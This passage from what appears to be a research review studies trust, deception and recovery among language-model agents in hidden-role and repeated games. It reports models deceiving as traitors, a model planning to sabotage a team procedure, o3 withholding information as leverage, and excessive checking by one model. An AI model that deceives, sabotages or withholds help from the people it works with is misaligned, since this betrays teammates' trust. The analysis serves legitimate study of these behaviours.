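Avalon has features of both games. Leaders can leave a suspect off the team, much as a victim in the two-player game can stop cooperating with the culprit. But when a failed mission leaves several suspects, the loyal players don't know whom to leave out, and a traitor can use the discussion to stay on the team. Whether messages help the loyal players recover therefore depends on how well they can tell an honest explanation from a false one. A result from one small model instructed to deceive can't settle how often current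 models can tell the difference.

### When a long memory prevents recovery

Early language models could be very unforgiving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 mostly defected, especially after the other player had defected even once. Later work suggests that the length of the game history a model sees affects how readily it cooperates again.

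Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven open-weight models in four repeated games without hidden roles. Two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds, with the results of the last 0 to 80 rounds in view. The games were these:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name an amount. Both receive the lower amount, with a bonus for the player who named it and a penalty for the other.
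- A public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a common pool.
- A "Trust Game", in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. This differs from the investment game, where one player risks money before the other responds.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was lower with 80 rounds of history in view than with two. The size of the drop varied greatly. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 93 to 7 percent, while Mistral-7B fell from 38 to 35 percent. The effect also depended on the game, since GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma at both lengths. With no history in view, the models usually cooperated much less than with two rounds.

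To test whether the models were struggling with long prompts, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation in the Trust Game recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the earlier drop was due to the content of the record, not its length. The models may not have been overreacting, because a partner with a long record of cooperation is safer to trust than one with a long record of defection.

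Evidence of overreaction comes from games in which one player saw two rounds of history and the other saw 80. In the Trust Game, the player with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama 4 Scout, for example, that player cooperated 32 percent of the time and the other player 4 percent. However, this game gives its two players different payoffs, and the player with the shorter memory always had the same seat, so the seat may explain some of the gap.

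Liu and colleagues also report that players with long memories spread distrust to the others in the public goods game, but this was not true of all models. Groups of three Llama 4 Scout players, for example, cooperated 83 percent of the time when all three had short memories and 89 to 90 percent when one or two had long ones.

In the models' written reasoning, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer as the history grew, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. For GPT-OSS-20B, the frequency of the cooperative words fell by 57 percent. The models seem to have stopped considering that cooperation could resume, without becoming more openly suspicious. In one Trust Game with a long history, Gemma 3 12B noted that its opponent kept defecting and decided to keep defecting too.

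Written reasoning may also reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues reran the games with models that gave only their choice. With 80 rounds in view, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 percent of the time in the Trust Game without written reasoning and 7 percent with it. But that comparison uses, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at that length, cooperation was lower with written reasoning in 17, higher in 4 and no different in 7. In the public goods game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 53 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

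These results may not apply directly to hidden-role games. Five Avalon missions produce a much shorter record than 80 rounds, and forgetting who sabotaged a mission would be a serious mistake. A long memory is more likely to do harm across games, if players still hold an old betrayal against someone after the program has dealt new roles.

The same caution applies to training models to be more forgiving. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about future rounds. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose from 35 to 100 percent in the Trust Game and from 50 to almost 100 percent in the public goods game. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate, whatever its partner had done. That habit works well among copies of the same model, but a loyal Avalon player who had it would keep choosing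 an exposed traitor as a teammate.

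## When is it better to trust fewer teammates?

A player who trusts fewer teammates avoids some traitors but also loses some help from loyal teammates. This report calls that exchange the selectivity trade-off, which is not an established term in research on language-model agents. The term labels the hypothesis that models which trust less are giving up loyal help in order to avoid traitors. They might instead be turning away more teammates without getting any better at telling traitors from loyal ones.

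### The arithmetic of one decision

Suppose a loyal player has many opportunities to trust a teammate. Let p be the share of these teammates who are loyal, H the rate at which the player trusts the loyal ones, and F the rate at which it trusts traitors. Trust quantity is then

pH + (1 − p)F

and the share of trust that is well placed, which is one measure of trust quality, is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

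If relying on a loyal teammate brings a benefit b, relying on a traitor costs c, and refusing to trust brings nothing, the average payoff per opportunity is

pHb − (1 − p)Fc

Now take a single teammate who is loyal with probability x. Trusting that teammate brings xb − (1 − x)c on average, which is positive when

x > c/(b + c)

The best threshold is therefore 1/2 when b = c and 1/4 when b = 3c. The 2/7 threshold in the investment game with a certain $10 follows from the same rule, with b = 5 and c = 2.

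*A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes a classic 1990 model from social science in which the decision to trust depends on the expected gain and loss. The paper is about network marketing, where recruiters tell stories that make the downside of recruiting friends and family look like a benefit. A traitor could use the same tactic by persuading the others that one failed mission hardly matters. It would then not have to seem as loyal to be trusted.

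### Three players compared

The table compares three hypothetical loyal players with one who trusts everybody, when half of their teammates are loyal. Payoffs are averages per opportunity, in units of c.

| Player | H | F | Trust quantity | Share well placed | Payoff if b = c | Payoff if b = 3c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 75% | 60% | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 35% | 86% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
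| C | 0.57 | 0.20 | 38.5% | 74% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Trusts everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

B is much more selective than A. B does better when a loyal teammate does as much good (b) as a traitor does harm (c). When the good is three times the harm, A does better, even though 40 percent of A's trust goes to traitors, and B does worse than someone who trusts everybody. A and B tie at b = 5c/3, where the loyal help B gives up (0.15b) equals the harm it avoids (0.25c).

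Which agent does better also depends on the share of traitors. If five in six teammates were innocent, as on an average day in Tekofsky's AI Village game, A would average 0.65 and B only 0.48 when b = c. A would do better unless a saboteur did more than three times as much harm as an innocent agent did good.

C trusts teammates about as rarely as B does, but it trusts fewer loyal teammates and twice as many traitors, so B does better however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. A low trust rate therefore doesn't show that a player chooses carefully whom to trust. In Chen's password game, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked a teammate who was always right almost as much as it checked a stranger.

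### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates discrimination (how well a judge tells two categories apart) from the threshold (how much evidence the judge needs before saying yes). *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem* applies it to judging whether faces look trustworthy. Calling a trustworthy face trustworthy is a hit, and calling an untrustworthy one trustworthy is a false alarm. Rejecting a trustworthy face is a miss, and rejecting an untrustworthy one is a correct rejection. In a hidden-role game, the hit rate H is the share of loyal teammates that an agent trusts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of disloyal ones it trusts.

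The usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0 and a rate of 84 percent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the player can't tell loyal players from traitors at all. For comparison, *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* cites 1.25 as a decent score for telling genuine banknotes from counterfeits.

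A and C are about equally good at telling loyal players from traitors (d′ = 1.03 and 1.02), and B is better than both (d′ = 1.53). C requires stronger evidence than A before trusting a teammate. C's stricter threshold suits the case where b = c, while A's more lenient one suits the case where b = 3c.

The share of trust that is well placed doesn't separate skill from caution. C's share is 74 percent and A's is 60 percent, entirely because C has a stricter threshold. A high trust rate isn't evidence of poor skill, either. A fourth player with about the same discrimination as B but a lenient threshold might trust 95 percent of loyal players and 55 percent of traitors. It would trust 75 percent of the time, as often as A, and would average 1.15 when b = 3c, more than anyone in the table.

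The d′ measure assumes that the evidence about each group follows a bell curve with the same spread, which may be badly wrong when some traitors sabotage immediately and others behave perfectly until the last mission. Votes alone also give only one H and one F per player. Private probabilities like those Mirakhor collected before each vote are more useful, because a researcher can apply many thresholds to them and see how well each one separates the two groups.

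### Thresholds in people and models

Betrayal can make people stricter without making them better judges. In *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape* (Son and Yoo, 2026), 62 people played a chase game with a computer-controlled character. Players watched a short clip of the character, judged whether it was helping or competing, and chose to speed it up or slow it down. In some blocks of rounds, the character then became more competitive than it had been in the clip.

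After these betrayals, players' d′ did not change significantly, but they needed clearer signs of help before they sped the character up. Unexpected help did not change how clear the signs had to be. Some extra caution made sense, because a character that looked helpful in those blocks was likely to turn competitive, but Son and Yoo call the added suspicion a bias because players were harsher than the clip warranted. Players also watched a betraying character more closely, and the more they looked away from their own character, the less they earned.

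Language models can also respond to evidence but still set the wrong threshold for trust. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 simulated tasks with imperfect partners but no teams or hidden roles. Each task had three consecutive decisions, and the prompt stated all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice for each one.

In one task, the model chose a contract for a partner. The best choice was the ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and a contract that tied payment to performance after the partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Both models were right to choose more protection after a failure, but they chose too much in both cases.

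For 24 of the tasks, Chu and Huang also ran a version that gave the model the exact probabilities implied by the evidence, but this did not reliably fix such errors. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. These models evidently had trouble both estimating probabilities and using them to make decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 tasks, so the tasks were not too hard in general.

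Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, compares nineteen older models with very different trust rates. The models assigned jobs to simulated workers at a school, on a farm and in a burning building. Half of the possible worker-job pairings were almost certain to succeed, and the rest were almost certain to fail. A model that turned down one worker could consider the next.

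Llama-2-7B trusted workers 74 percent of the time, including many who were unsuited to the job, and about 70 percent of its jobs succeeded. Gemma-2-9B trusted workers only 10 percent of the time and had the lowest success rate of all. It often turned down well-suited workers and left jobs with nobody to do them. Neither model was good at telling suitable workers from unsuitable ones, but trusting too many workers did far less damage than trusting too few.

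That result depends on the stakes. A job with no worker counted as a failure, just like a job given to the wrong worker, so the only harm from a bad choice was losing the chance to try somebody else. This made c small in the formula. A traitor on an Avalon team does active harm, which makes Gemma's caution easier to justify there, though it would still need to be directed at the right players.

### When refusing has a price

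The formula assumes that refusing to trust brings nothing. If refusing is worth v instead, the threshold becomes

(c + v)/(b + c)

In Avalon, v depends on what happens after the team is rejected. If a loyal player is teamed with two random partners, the chance that both are loyal is only 1/6, but rejecting the team gains nothing if the next one will be just as random. Under rules where a fifth rejection loses the game, rejecting the fifth team is at least as bad as a sabotaged mission, so v is −c or lower, the threshold falls to zero, and a loyal player should approve any team.

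Refusing to trust teammates can also deprive a player of information. Patel explains that loyal players in Blood on the Clocktower want to share what they know with players they trust and reason with them. A player who confides in nobody reveals nothing to traitors, but can't combine its clues with anyone else's.

Whether a team is approved also depends on the other players' votes. Suppose the three loyal players in five-player Avalon vote independently, each approving a clean team with probability H and a team containing a traitor with probability F. Suppose also that the two traitors always approve teams containing a traitor and reject clean ones. A clean team then needs all three loyal votes and passes with probability H³. A team with a traitor needs only one loyal vote and passes with probability 1 − (1 − F)³.

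Three players like A would approve 73 percent of clean teams and 94 percent of teams with a traitor. Three players like B would approve 22 percent and 27 percent. B's group approves far fewer bad teams, but if clean and bad teams come up equally often, it approves almost as many bad teams per clean one as A's group does. B's individual advantage nearly disappears because a bad team passes if even one loyal player mistakenly approves it, and a clean team fails if even one loyal player rejects it. In real games, votes are public and follow a discussion, so loyal players could coordinate, and traitors who always approved bad teams and rejected clean ones would soon expose themselves.

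### What trust teaches

Relying on a teammate is also a way to learn about them. A player who keeps Alice off every mission never sees what she would have done. The loyal side in Avalon can lose two missions and still win, so taking a risk to learn about someone can make sense on the first mission even though it would be foolish on the last.

Some models overlook this benefit. In one of Chu and Huang's tasks, a model could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, at an initial expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both routes revealed only whether at least one had worked, while relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right. If the model then made the best later choices, relying on one adviser cost 8.681 in total, compared with 9.282 for reserving both routes.

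Fifteen tasks rewarded accepting a higher initial cost in order to learn. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in all 15, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12 each, Claude Sonnet 5 in one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Sonnet was willing to pay for information presented as a check. In seven matched pairs of tasks, it bought the useful audit every time but never chose the informative way of working together.

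Sonnet also ran unnecessary checks, in 29 of the 32 tasks where the best choice was to check nobody. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary checks could not have improved any later decision even if they had been free. Frequent checking can therefore be a sign that a model is poor at judging what is worth knowing, and it is a weak indicator of how well the model chooses whom to trust.

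### How others respond

Distrust can also change how teammates behave. Chu and Huang cite research in which intrusive oversight made people put in less effort. Liu and colleagues' public goods game gave mixed evidence on this for language models. In hidden-role games, a loyal player who rejects a team with no traitors also looks like a traitor to the players on it, because traitors want to block such teams. Those players may then leave that player off later teams, even though the loyal side normally needs all three of its members to win.

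Caution can also deter traitors, as being watched did with some of the saboteurs in Tekofsky's game. GPT-5.1 planned to design the team's egg-scanning procedure so that it could more easily sneak an egg through, then lost its nerve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to sabotage at all because it might be voted out of building the game, and presented the refusal as an ethical choice. If scrutiny deters sabotage, caution has a benefit that the formula leaves out, because even a trusted traitor does less harm.

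Other traitors wait before sabotaging a mission. If loyal players trust only those who have been on two successful missions, such a traitor can qualify by playing Success twice, while a loyal player whom nobody has chosen for a mission can't qualify. The stricter rule then lowers H and may leave F almost unchanged.

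## Do more capable models trust less?

The claim that more capable models trust less because they choose more carefully has three parts: they trust less often, they are better at telling loyal players from traitors, and their better judgment is why they trust less.

Better judgment doesn't necessarily reduce trust. If half of a player's teammates are loyal, a player who could always tell which ones were loyal would trust 50 percent of them. As their judgment improved, a player who trusts 75 percent would trust fewer teammates, while one who trusts 35 percent would trust more. Gemma-2-9B, which often turned down well-suited workers in Plebe's experiment, would have had to trust far more to judge them accurately. Better judgment can therefore explain lower trust only if less capable models are too trusting to begin with.

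### Do they trust less often?

Hidden-role studies mostly report wins, votes and suspicion, not how often loyal players trust other players, so the best evidence comes from simpler games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games without hidden roles, matching every model with every other and with itself. The oldest was GPT-4o, from May 2024. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two models.

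One of the games is a version of the investment game. A partner already holds $1 of the investor's money, and the investor decides whether to hand over another $4. The partner quadruples whatever it holds and, without seeing the investor's decision, chooses whether to split the proceeds or keep them. An investor who hands over the $4 ends up with $10 if the partner splits and nothing if it doesn't. An investor who keeps the $4 ends up with $6 if the partner splits and $4 if it doesn't. If the partner splits with probability x, handing over the money has the higher expected payoff when 10x > 6x + 4(1 − x), or x > 1/2.

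The average payoffs show how often investors took this risk. The two players earn a combined $20 if the investor hands over the money and $8 if it doesn't, whatever the partner does. If investors hand over the money a fraction t of the time, the average payoff per player is 4 + 6t dollars.

| Version of the game | Average payoff | Implied rate of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Played once | 4.56 | 9% |
| Repeated with the same partner | 9.31 | 89% |
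| New partner each round, whose recent record is visible | 8.00 | 67% |
| As above, plus the records of that partner's own partners | 6.55 | 43% |

In games played only once, the newer models almost always chose the uncooperative action, while the older GPT-4o chose the cooperative one about half the time. GPT-4o was the investor in one game in six, so it could account for most of the 9 percent. The newer models did trust less than GPT-4o in these games, and holding back was the better choice. GPT-4o was the only partner likely to split the money, so the chance of a split was about 1 in 12. An investor who took the risk would have averaged less than $1, compared with about $4.17 for holding back.

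But an ability to tell partners apart can't explain this difference, because a game played once gives the investor no record to judge them by. The newer models also refused nearly everyone. GPT-4o's choices may not show much trust either. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it worked out the best action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

When the partner stayed the same, the newer models trusted it most of the time. The overall rate of taking the risk was 89 percent, so even if GPT-4o had taken it in every round, the others must have taken it at least 86 percent of the time on average. In Chen's password game, too, the more capable models mostly came to check a reliable teammate much less.

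More capable models don't always trust less often. When the game changed, the same models went from trusting hardly anyone to trusting almost everyone, a far larger difference than capability has been shown to make. More information about partners didn't always increase cooperation. Across the four games, models that met a new partner each round cooperated less with one that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

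### Why less cooperation is not less trust

Some studies report that more capable models cooperate less, but this may not reflect distrust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields a higher payoff even against a partner who is certain to cooperate, so a model may defect even if it fully trusts its partner to cooperate.

In Tewolde and colleagues' one-off version of the games, the newer models nearly always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so with and without reasoning before each move, so the reasoning didn't cause its defection. The newer models also cooperated readily when it was in their interest. In another version, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as to cooperate only if everyone hands over their decision. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average over the four games rose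 from 0.07 to 0.70 with a mediator. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model without a mediator, did worst with one, at 0.24. Relying on a mediator whose plan is public and binding takes little trust, so this result, too, mostly reflects how well models follow their incentives.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed even the incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds completing tasks, each requiring four pieces of information scattered among the players. Players could send a piece without penalty and keep their own copy, and all were instructed to maximize the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for information, sending it and submitting tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent, but o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, reached only 17 percent.

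The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether o3 was unable or unwilling to do better. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the work. When the program made all the requests, and o3 only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, o3 reached 15 percent. In 39 percent of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip".

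This is a failure to cooperate rather than to trust, because the sender risks nothing. The recipient takes the risk, because it is penalized for submitting a task that contains a false value. Measuring trust would require data on how readily recipients used what others sent them, which the study doesn't report. A copy of o3 that waits for the others to send first may well doubt that they will return the favor, but it would lose nothing by sending first even if they didn't.

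Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld deliberately and hadn't misunderstood, but one of its notes is evidence against this. In it, o3 planned to wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders keep whatever they send. It is also unclear why o3-mini's total fell from 50 to 17 percent of the maximum when the program made the requests, given that it answered 95 percent of requests in ordinary games. Automating the requests may itself have changed how o3-mini behaved.

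The study also does not show that capability reduces cooperation. Across the eight models, the correlation between the number of tasks completed and a rating based on people's preferences among chatbots was 0.16. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

### Are they better at telling who is loyal?

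*The Traitors* seems to show the opposite. Curvo ran ten games with copies of each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Three of the ten players are traitors. Nights and days work as in Werewolf, and the program reveals the role of anyone voted out. The loyal players win by removing all the traitors, and the traitors win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

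| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal players' votes that named a traitor | 10% | 55% | 56% |
| Traitors who survived | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| Loyal players who survived | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| Loyal players who voted for their side's most common choice | 58% | 73% | 83% |
| Players who voted for the same person as the day before | 10% | 16% | 3% |

Curvo concludes that more advanced models are better at deceiving and easier to deceive. GPT-4o's loyal players certainly voted badly. A loyal player who votes at random among the eight others names a traitor 37.5 percent of the time on the first day, and 50 percent on the second if nobody has caught a traitor. Their rate of 10 percent is so far below chance that something must have steered the votes toward loyal players, and the traitors' persuasion is the obvious candidate.

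None of these measures shows how much the players trusted one another. Everyone has to vote against exactly one person a day, so suspicious and trusting players cast the same number of votes. Curvo treats the last row of the table as a measure of how stable trust is, but players who agreed on whom to vote out all have to switch to someone else afterward, because that person is gone. DeepSeek-V3's low stability may therefore be a by-product of its high agreement.

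The results also contradict each other. By the paper's measure of successful deception, the traitors got a loyal player voted out in every round, with every model. Yet two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's and DeepSeek-V3's traitors left the game, which traitors do only when the players vote them out. Curvo describes the findings as preliminary, and the capability ranking is uncertain because DeepSeek-V3 was a large model that competed with GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini provide a clear comparison between a more capable model and a less capable one.

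A bigger problem is that these games were self-play, so the loyal players run by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each had to detect only traitors run by their own model.

A simple example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that half of a player's teammates are loyal and that loyal players never make a suspicious slip. An older model's traitors slip 60 percent of the time and a newer model's 20 percent. Suppose also that the two models are equally good judges as loyal players, so that both notice every slip and know how often the traitors they face make one. The chance that a teammate who hasn't slipped is loyal is

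0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

against the older model's traitors, and

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

against the newer model's.

If both models trust anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be loyal, then in self-play the older model trusts 40 percent of traitors and the newer one trusts 80 percent, so the newer model looks more gullible. If both require 60 percent instead, the older model behaves as before, but the newer one trusts nobody and looks much more cautious. In each comparison, the difference between the models comes entirely from their traitors, because their loyal players follow the same rule.

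GPT-4o's poor voting could therefore be due entirely to its traitors. The games do support the narrower conclusion that GPT-4o's ability to deceive exceeded its ability to detect deception by a wider margin than GPT-4o-mini's did.

### Werewolf between different models

Foaster's 2025 Werewolf benchmark avoided this confound by having one model play both werewolves and another play all four villagers. One villager was the Seer, and another was the Witch, who had one potion to save a player and one to kill a player. Each pair of models played ten matches, with each model playing the werewolves in some and the villagers in the others. Each model received separate Elo ratings as a werewolf and as a villager.

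GPT-5 came first in both roles, with ratings of 1,508 as a werewolf and 1,476 as a villager. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second-best villager (1,360) but an ordinary werewolf (1,163), and GPT-OSS-120B came last in both roles (931 and 1,030). Across the ten models with both ratings, the correlation between the two was 0.70, but that depends on GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Among the other eight, models that lied well as werewolves were not reliably good at catching liars as villagers (the correlation was −0.32, which could be chance).

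The benchmark also shows how much the opponents matter. The villagers voted out one of their own on about 93 percent of first days when GPT-5 played the werewolves, but on only about 41 percent when GPT-5-mini did. Random voting would do so 60 to 67 percent of the time, depending on whether anyone had died in the night. In self-play, GPT-5's villagers would have faced the hardest opponents and GPT-OSS-120B's the easiest.

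A villager rating reflects more than how well a model tells allies from enemies, because villagers also win by using their potions well and organizing the vote. Still, in Mirakhor's *Among Us* experiments, loyal players' win ratings closely tracked how well they identified traitors. Patel's Clocktower ratings are less useful here because a model could earn a high rating by lying well.

Foaster's transcripts include some weaker villagers who trusted too much and others who trusted too little, so better judgment would not always have reduced trust. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the Witch and had used its potion to save another player. When a werewolf claimed to be the player the Witch had saved, Flash confirmed the story, though it knew otherwise, and declared the werewolf innocent. In another game, the Seer truthfully announced that the mayor was a werewolf. Two villagers played by GPT-OSS-120B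 objected that there was no concrete proof, then voted out the Seer.

Strong models made such mistakes too. Grok-4, playing the Witch, defended a mayor who was really a GPT-5 werewolf, arguing that the mayor's orderly procedure was helping the village. Grok-4's main suspect was the real Seer, who had accused the mayor.

### Learning from a track record

Judging peers by their past answers is a simpler task because the unreliable peers are wrong but not hostile. Most models in *Epistemic Context Learning* were good at identifying the most reliable peer, although two small ones struggled on harder questions.

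A model may recognize a reliable peer without using that knowledge. In one study, researchers trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, to answer questions after seeing the answers of two peers. One peer had been right in all five previous rounds and the other had been wrong in all five. For the test, the researchers swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse.

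On math problems where the peers gave only their final answers, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent and Llama's rose from 43 to 51. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests a test of 37 problems, so the changes amount to four problems for Qwen and three for Llama. Both of these small models trusted their peers too much, and neither seems to have relied much on the record. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy fell to 5 percent, although a version trained to work alone solved 65 percent.

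The order in which the models read the material caused part of the problem. When the untrained models had to study the record and describe each peer before seeing the new question, Llama's accuracy on programming problems rose from 38 to 64 percent. The paper also reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained to do this outperformed one about eight times its size, but the larger model hadn't seen the record. A better procedure can evidently make up for some lack of capability.

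The claim that more capable models are better at judging whom to trust has moderate support. GPT-5 was the best villager against a range of opponents, and larger models were better at recognizing reliable peers. In Bauer's Secret Hitler games, only the two reasoning models identified roles better than chance. In Yang and colleagues' study of accusations, only the largest models treated a distrusted accuser's word as a sign that the accused was innocent. The advantage may not extend to traitors who have good records until they betray someone. In Patel's game, the Opus 5.5 players who came to trust the Demon most were among the most capable models available.

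### Does better judgment explain lower trust?

There is little evidence for this part of the idea, and there are few cases for it to explain. Newer models clearly trusted less only in the one-round investment game, where they had no way to tell partners apart. When they had a record to judge partners by, they mostly trusted more.

If a future study found that more capable models trust less in hidden-role games, better judgment would be only one possible reason. Models differ in how cautious they are before they see any evidence, and companies may train their models to different levels of caution, so comparing a small model from one company with a large model from another mixes the effects of capability and provider. Reasoning effort can also matter. In Ellawela's games, GPT-5.1's traitors were more patient when they reasoned for longer. The prompt can matter too. One added sentence made Claude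 Opus 5 far less deceptive in Four Bridges, and a sentence about the danger of traitors could affect trust just as much.

A cross-play experiment in five-player Avalon could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would keep the same models in four seats, including both traitors, and change only the model in the remaining loyal seat. They would compare older and newer models from the same provider in that seat, with the same prompt and reasoning effort, then repeat the series with weaker and stronger traitors. Shuffling names and seats and rewriting every speech in a uniform style would limit the effect of preferences for particular names or familiar styles.

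The tested player would still influence the game by talking. A sharp questioner might provoke a traitor into a slip that a quieter player would not see. To give every model the same evidence, the researchers could also stop recorded games just before a vote and show each model the same positions, half with a clean team and half with a traitor on the team. Each model would state the probability that the team was clean and then vote. Yang and colleagues did something similar with accusations in Werewolf, but they collected opinions instead of votes.

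If approval fell from 50 to 40 percent, a study would need about 385 independent votes per model to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Votes from the same game aren't fully independent, so the number needed would be higher. *The Traitors* ran ten games per model, which would be far too few.

Approval rates would show whether more capable models trust less, and the gap between their approval rates for clean teams and for teams with a traitor would show whether they judge better. To test whether better judgment explains the lower trust, researchers could apply the weaker model's approval threshold to the stronger model's stated probabilities. Suppose the weaker model approves 60 percent of teams and the stronger one 40 percent. If the combination approves 42 percent, different beliefs account for 18 of the 20 points. If it approves 58 percent, the stronger model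 is mainly applying a stricter threshold. In the first case, researchers would still need to check that the stronger model's beliefs were more accurate, since a model can be more suspicious of its teammates without judging them better.

This calculation assumes that models vote according to the probabilities they state. Chu and Huang found that giving models the correct probabilities didn't reliably correct their decisions, which casts some doubt on this assumption. The researchers could test it by showing the weaker model the stronger model's probabilities before it votes. If its approval rate doesn't change, its votes must depend on something other than the probabilities.

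## Do trust quality and recovery matter more than the amount of trust?

The argument that quality and recovery matter more than the amount of trust has three premises. Trust helps a team only when it goes to loyal players. Trusting more without getting better at telling loyal players from traitors gives traitors more openings. Some betrayals will succeed whatever the loyal players do, so the result also depends on how they play afterward. If these premises hold, anyone comparing agents should consider whom they trust and how they recover before how much they trust.

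Trusting a traitor can help the loyal side for a while, so the first premise isn't strictly true. A traitor who plays Success on an early Avalon mission gives the loyal side one of the three successes it needs, and can't take it back. On average, though, trusting a traitor hurts the loyal side.

### Does well-placed trust win games?

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents as the loyal side in six-player Avalon, with four loyal players, two traitors and no Merlin. The paper's own agent, GRAIL, uses a language model to talk and to interpret what others say, and a separate statistical model, trained on records of more than 100,000 games, to estimate who the traitors are. GRAIL approves a team only if it calculates that every member is more likely to be loyal than not.

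Each loyal team played 20 games against each of four kinds of traitor. GRAIL won 75 percent of its games, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 won 71 percent. ReCon, an older agent design, won 43 percent, and OpenAI's o4-mini won 38 percent. GRAIL also voted the most accurately in telling teams with a traitor from teams without one.

GRAIL's voting rule is not especially strict. At the start of a six-player game, each of the other five players is loyal with probability 3/5. Given these exact probabilities, the rule would approve any two of them, even though the chance that both are loyal is only 3/10. GRAIL's advantage probably came from better estimates as the game went on.

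One good judge made little difference to the loyal side. Rahimirad and colleagues filled the four loyal seats with different mixtures of GRAIL and ReCon players. With zero, one, two, three and four GRAIL players, the loyal side won 20, 23, 43, 65 and 68 percent of games. The voting rule may explain this pattern. *InMind* (2025) describes a version of Avalon with the same team sizes, in which a team needs a majority of votes, or four out of six. Two traitors who want a bad team approved must therefore persuade two loyal players. If GRAIL players always voted correctly, the traitors could still find two others to persuade with one GRAIL player at the table, but not with three.

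Better information about roles doesn't always lead to better decisions about whom to trust. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,080 nine-player games of Werewolf, each with three werewolves. In some games, a program used the evidence available to each player to estimate how likely the others were to be werewolves, and added the estimates to that player's prompt. The loyal side won 39.0 percent of 200 games when everyone received these estimates and 20.5 percent of 200 games when nobody did.

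Gao and colleagues leave the cause of this improvement open, and it may not have been better judgment by the loyal players. When only the loyal players received the estimates, they won 25.3 percent of games, close enough to 20.5 percent that the difference could be chance. When only the werewolves received them, the loyal side won 31.3 percent. If the estimates worked by improving loyal players' judgment, the loyal players should have gained at least as much when only they had them. Players also chose the program's top suspect only 21 percent of the time, and a prompt that pressed them harder to do so didn't improve the loyal side's results.

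One result does look like better judgment. The Witch is a loyal player with a single dose of poison. Without the estimates, the Witch used it in 29 games and killed a loyal player in 22 of them. With the estimates, the Witch used it in 11 games and killed a loyal player in 4. The Witch killed 7 werewolves in each set of games. The numbers are small, but if the Witch had only become more reluctant to use the poison, it would normally have killed fewer werewolves too.

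Players who suspect everyone about equally have little basis for choosing whom to vote out, so general suspicion can't replace the ability to tell loyal players from disloyal ones. In Werewolf games run by Agarwal and colleagues, players suspected loyal players about as much as werewolves. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers won 10, and the rest had no declared winner, though inconsistencies in the study make the exact figures doubtful.

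### Does more trust give traitors more openings?

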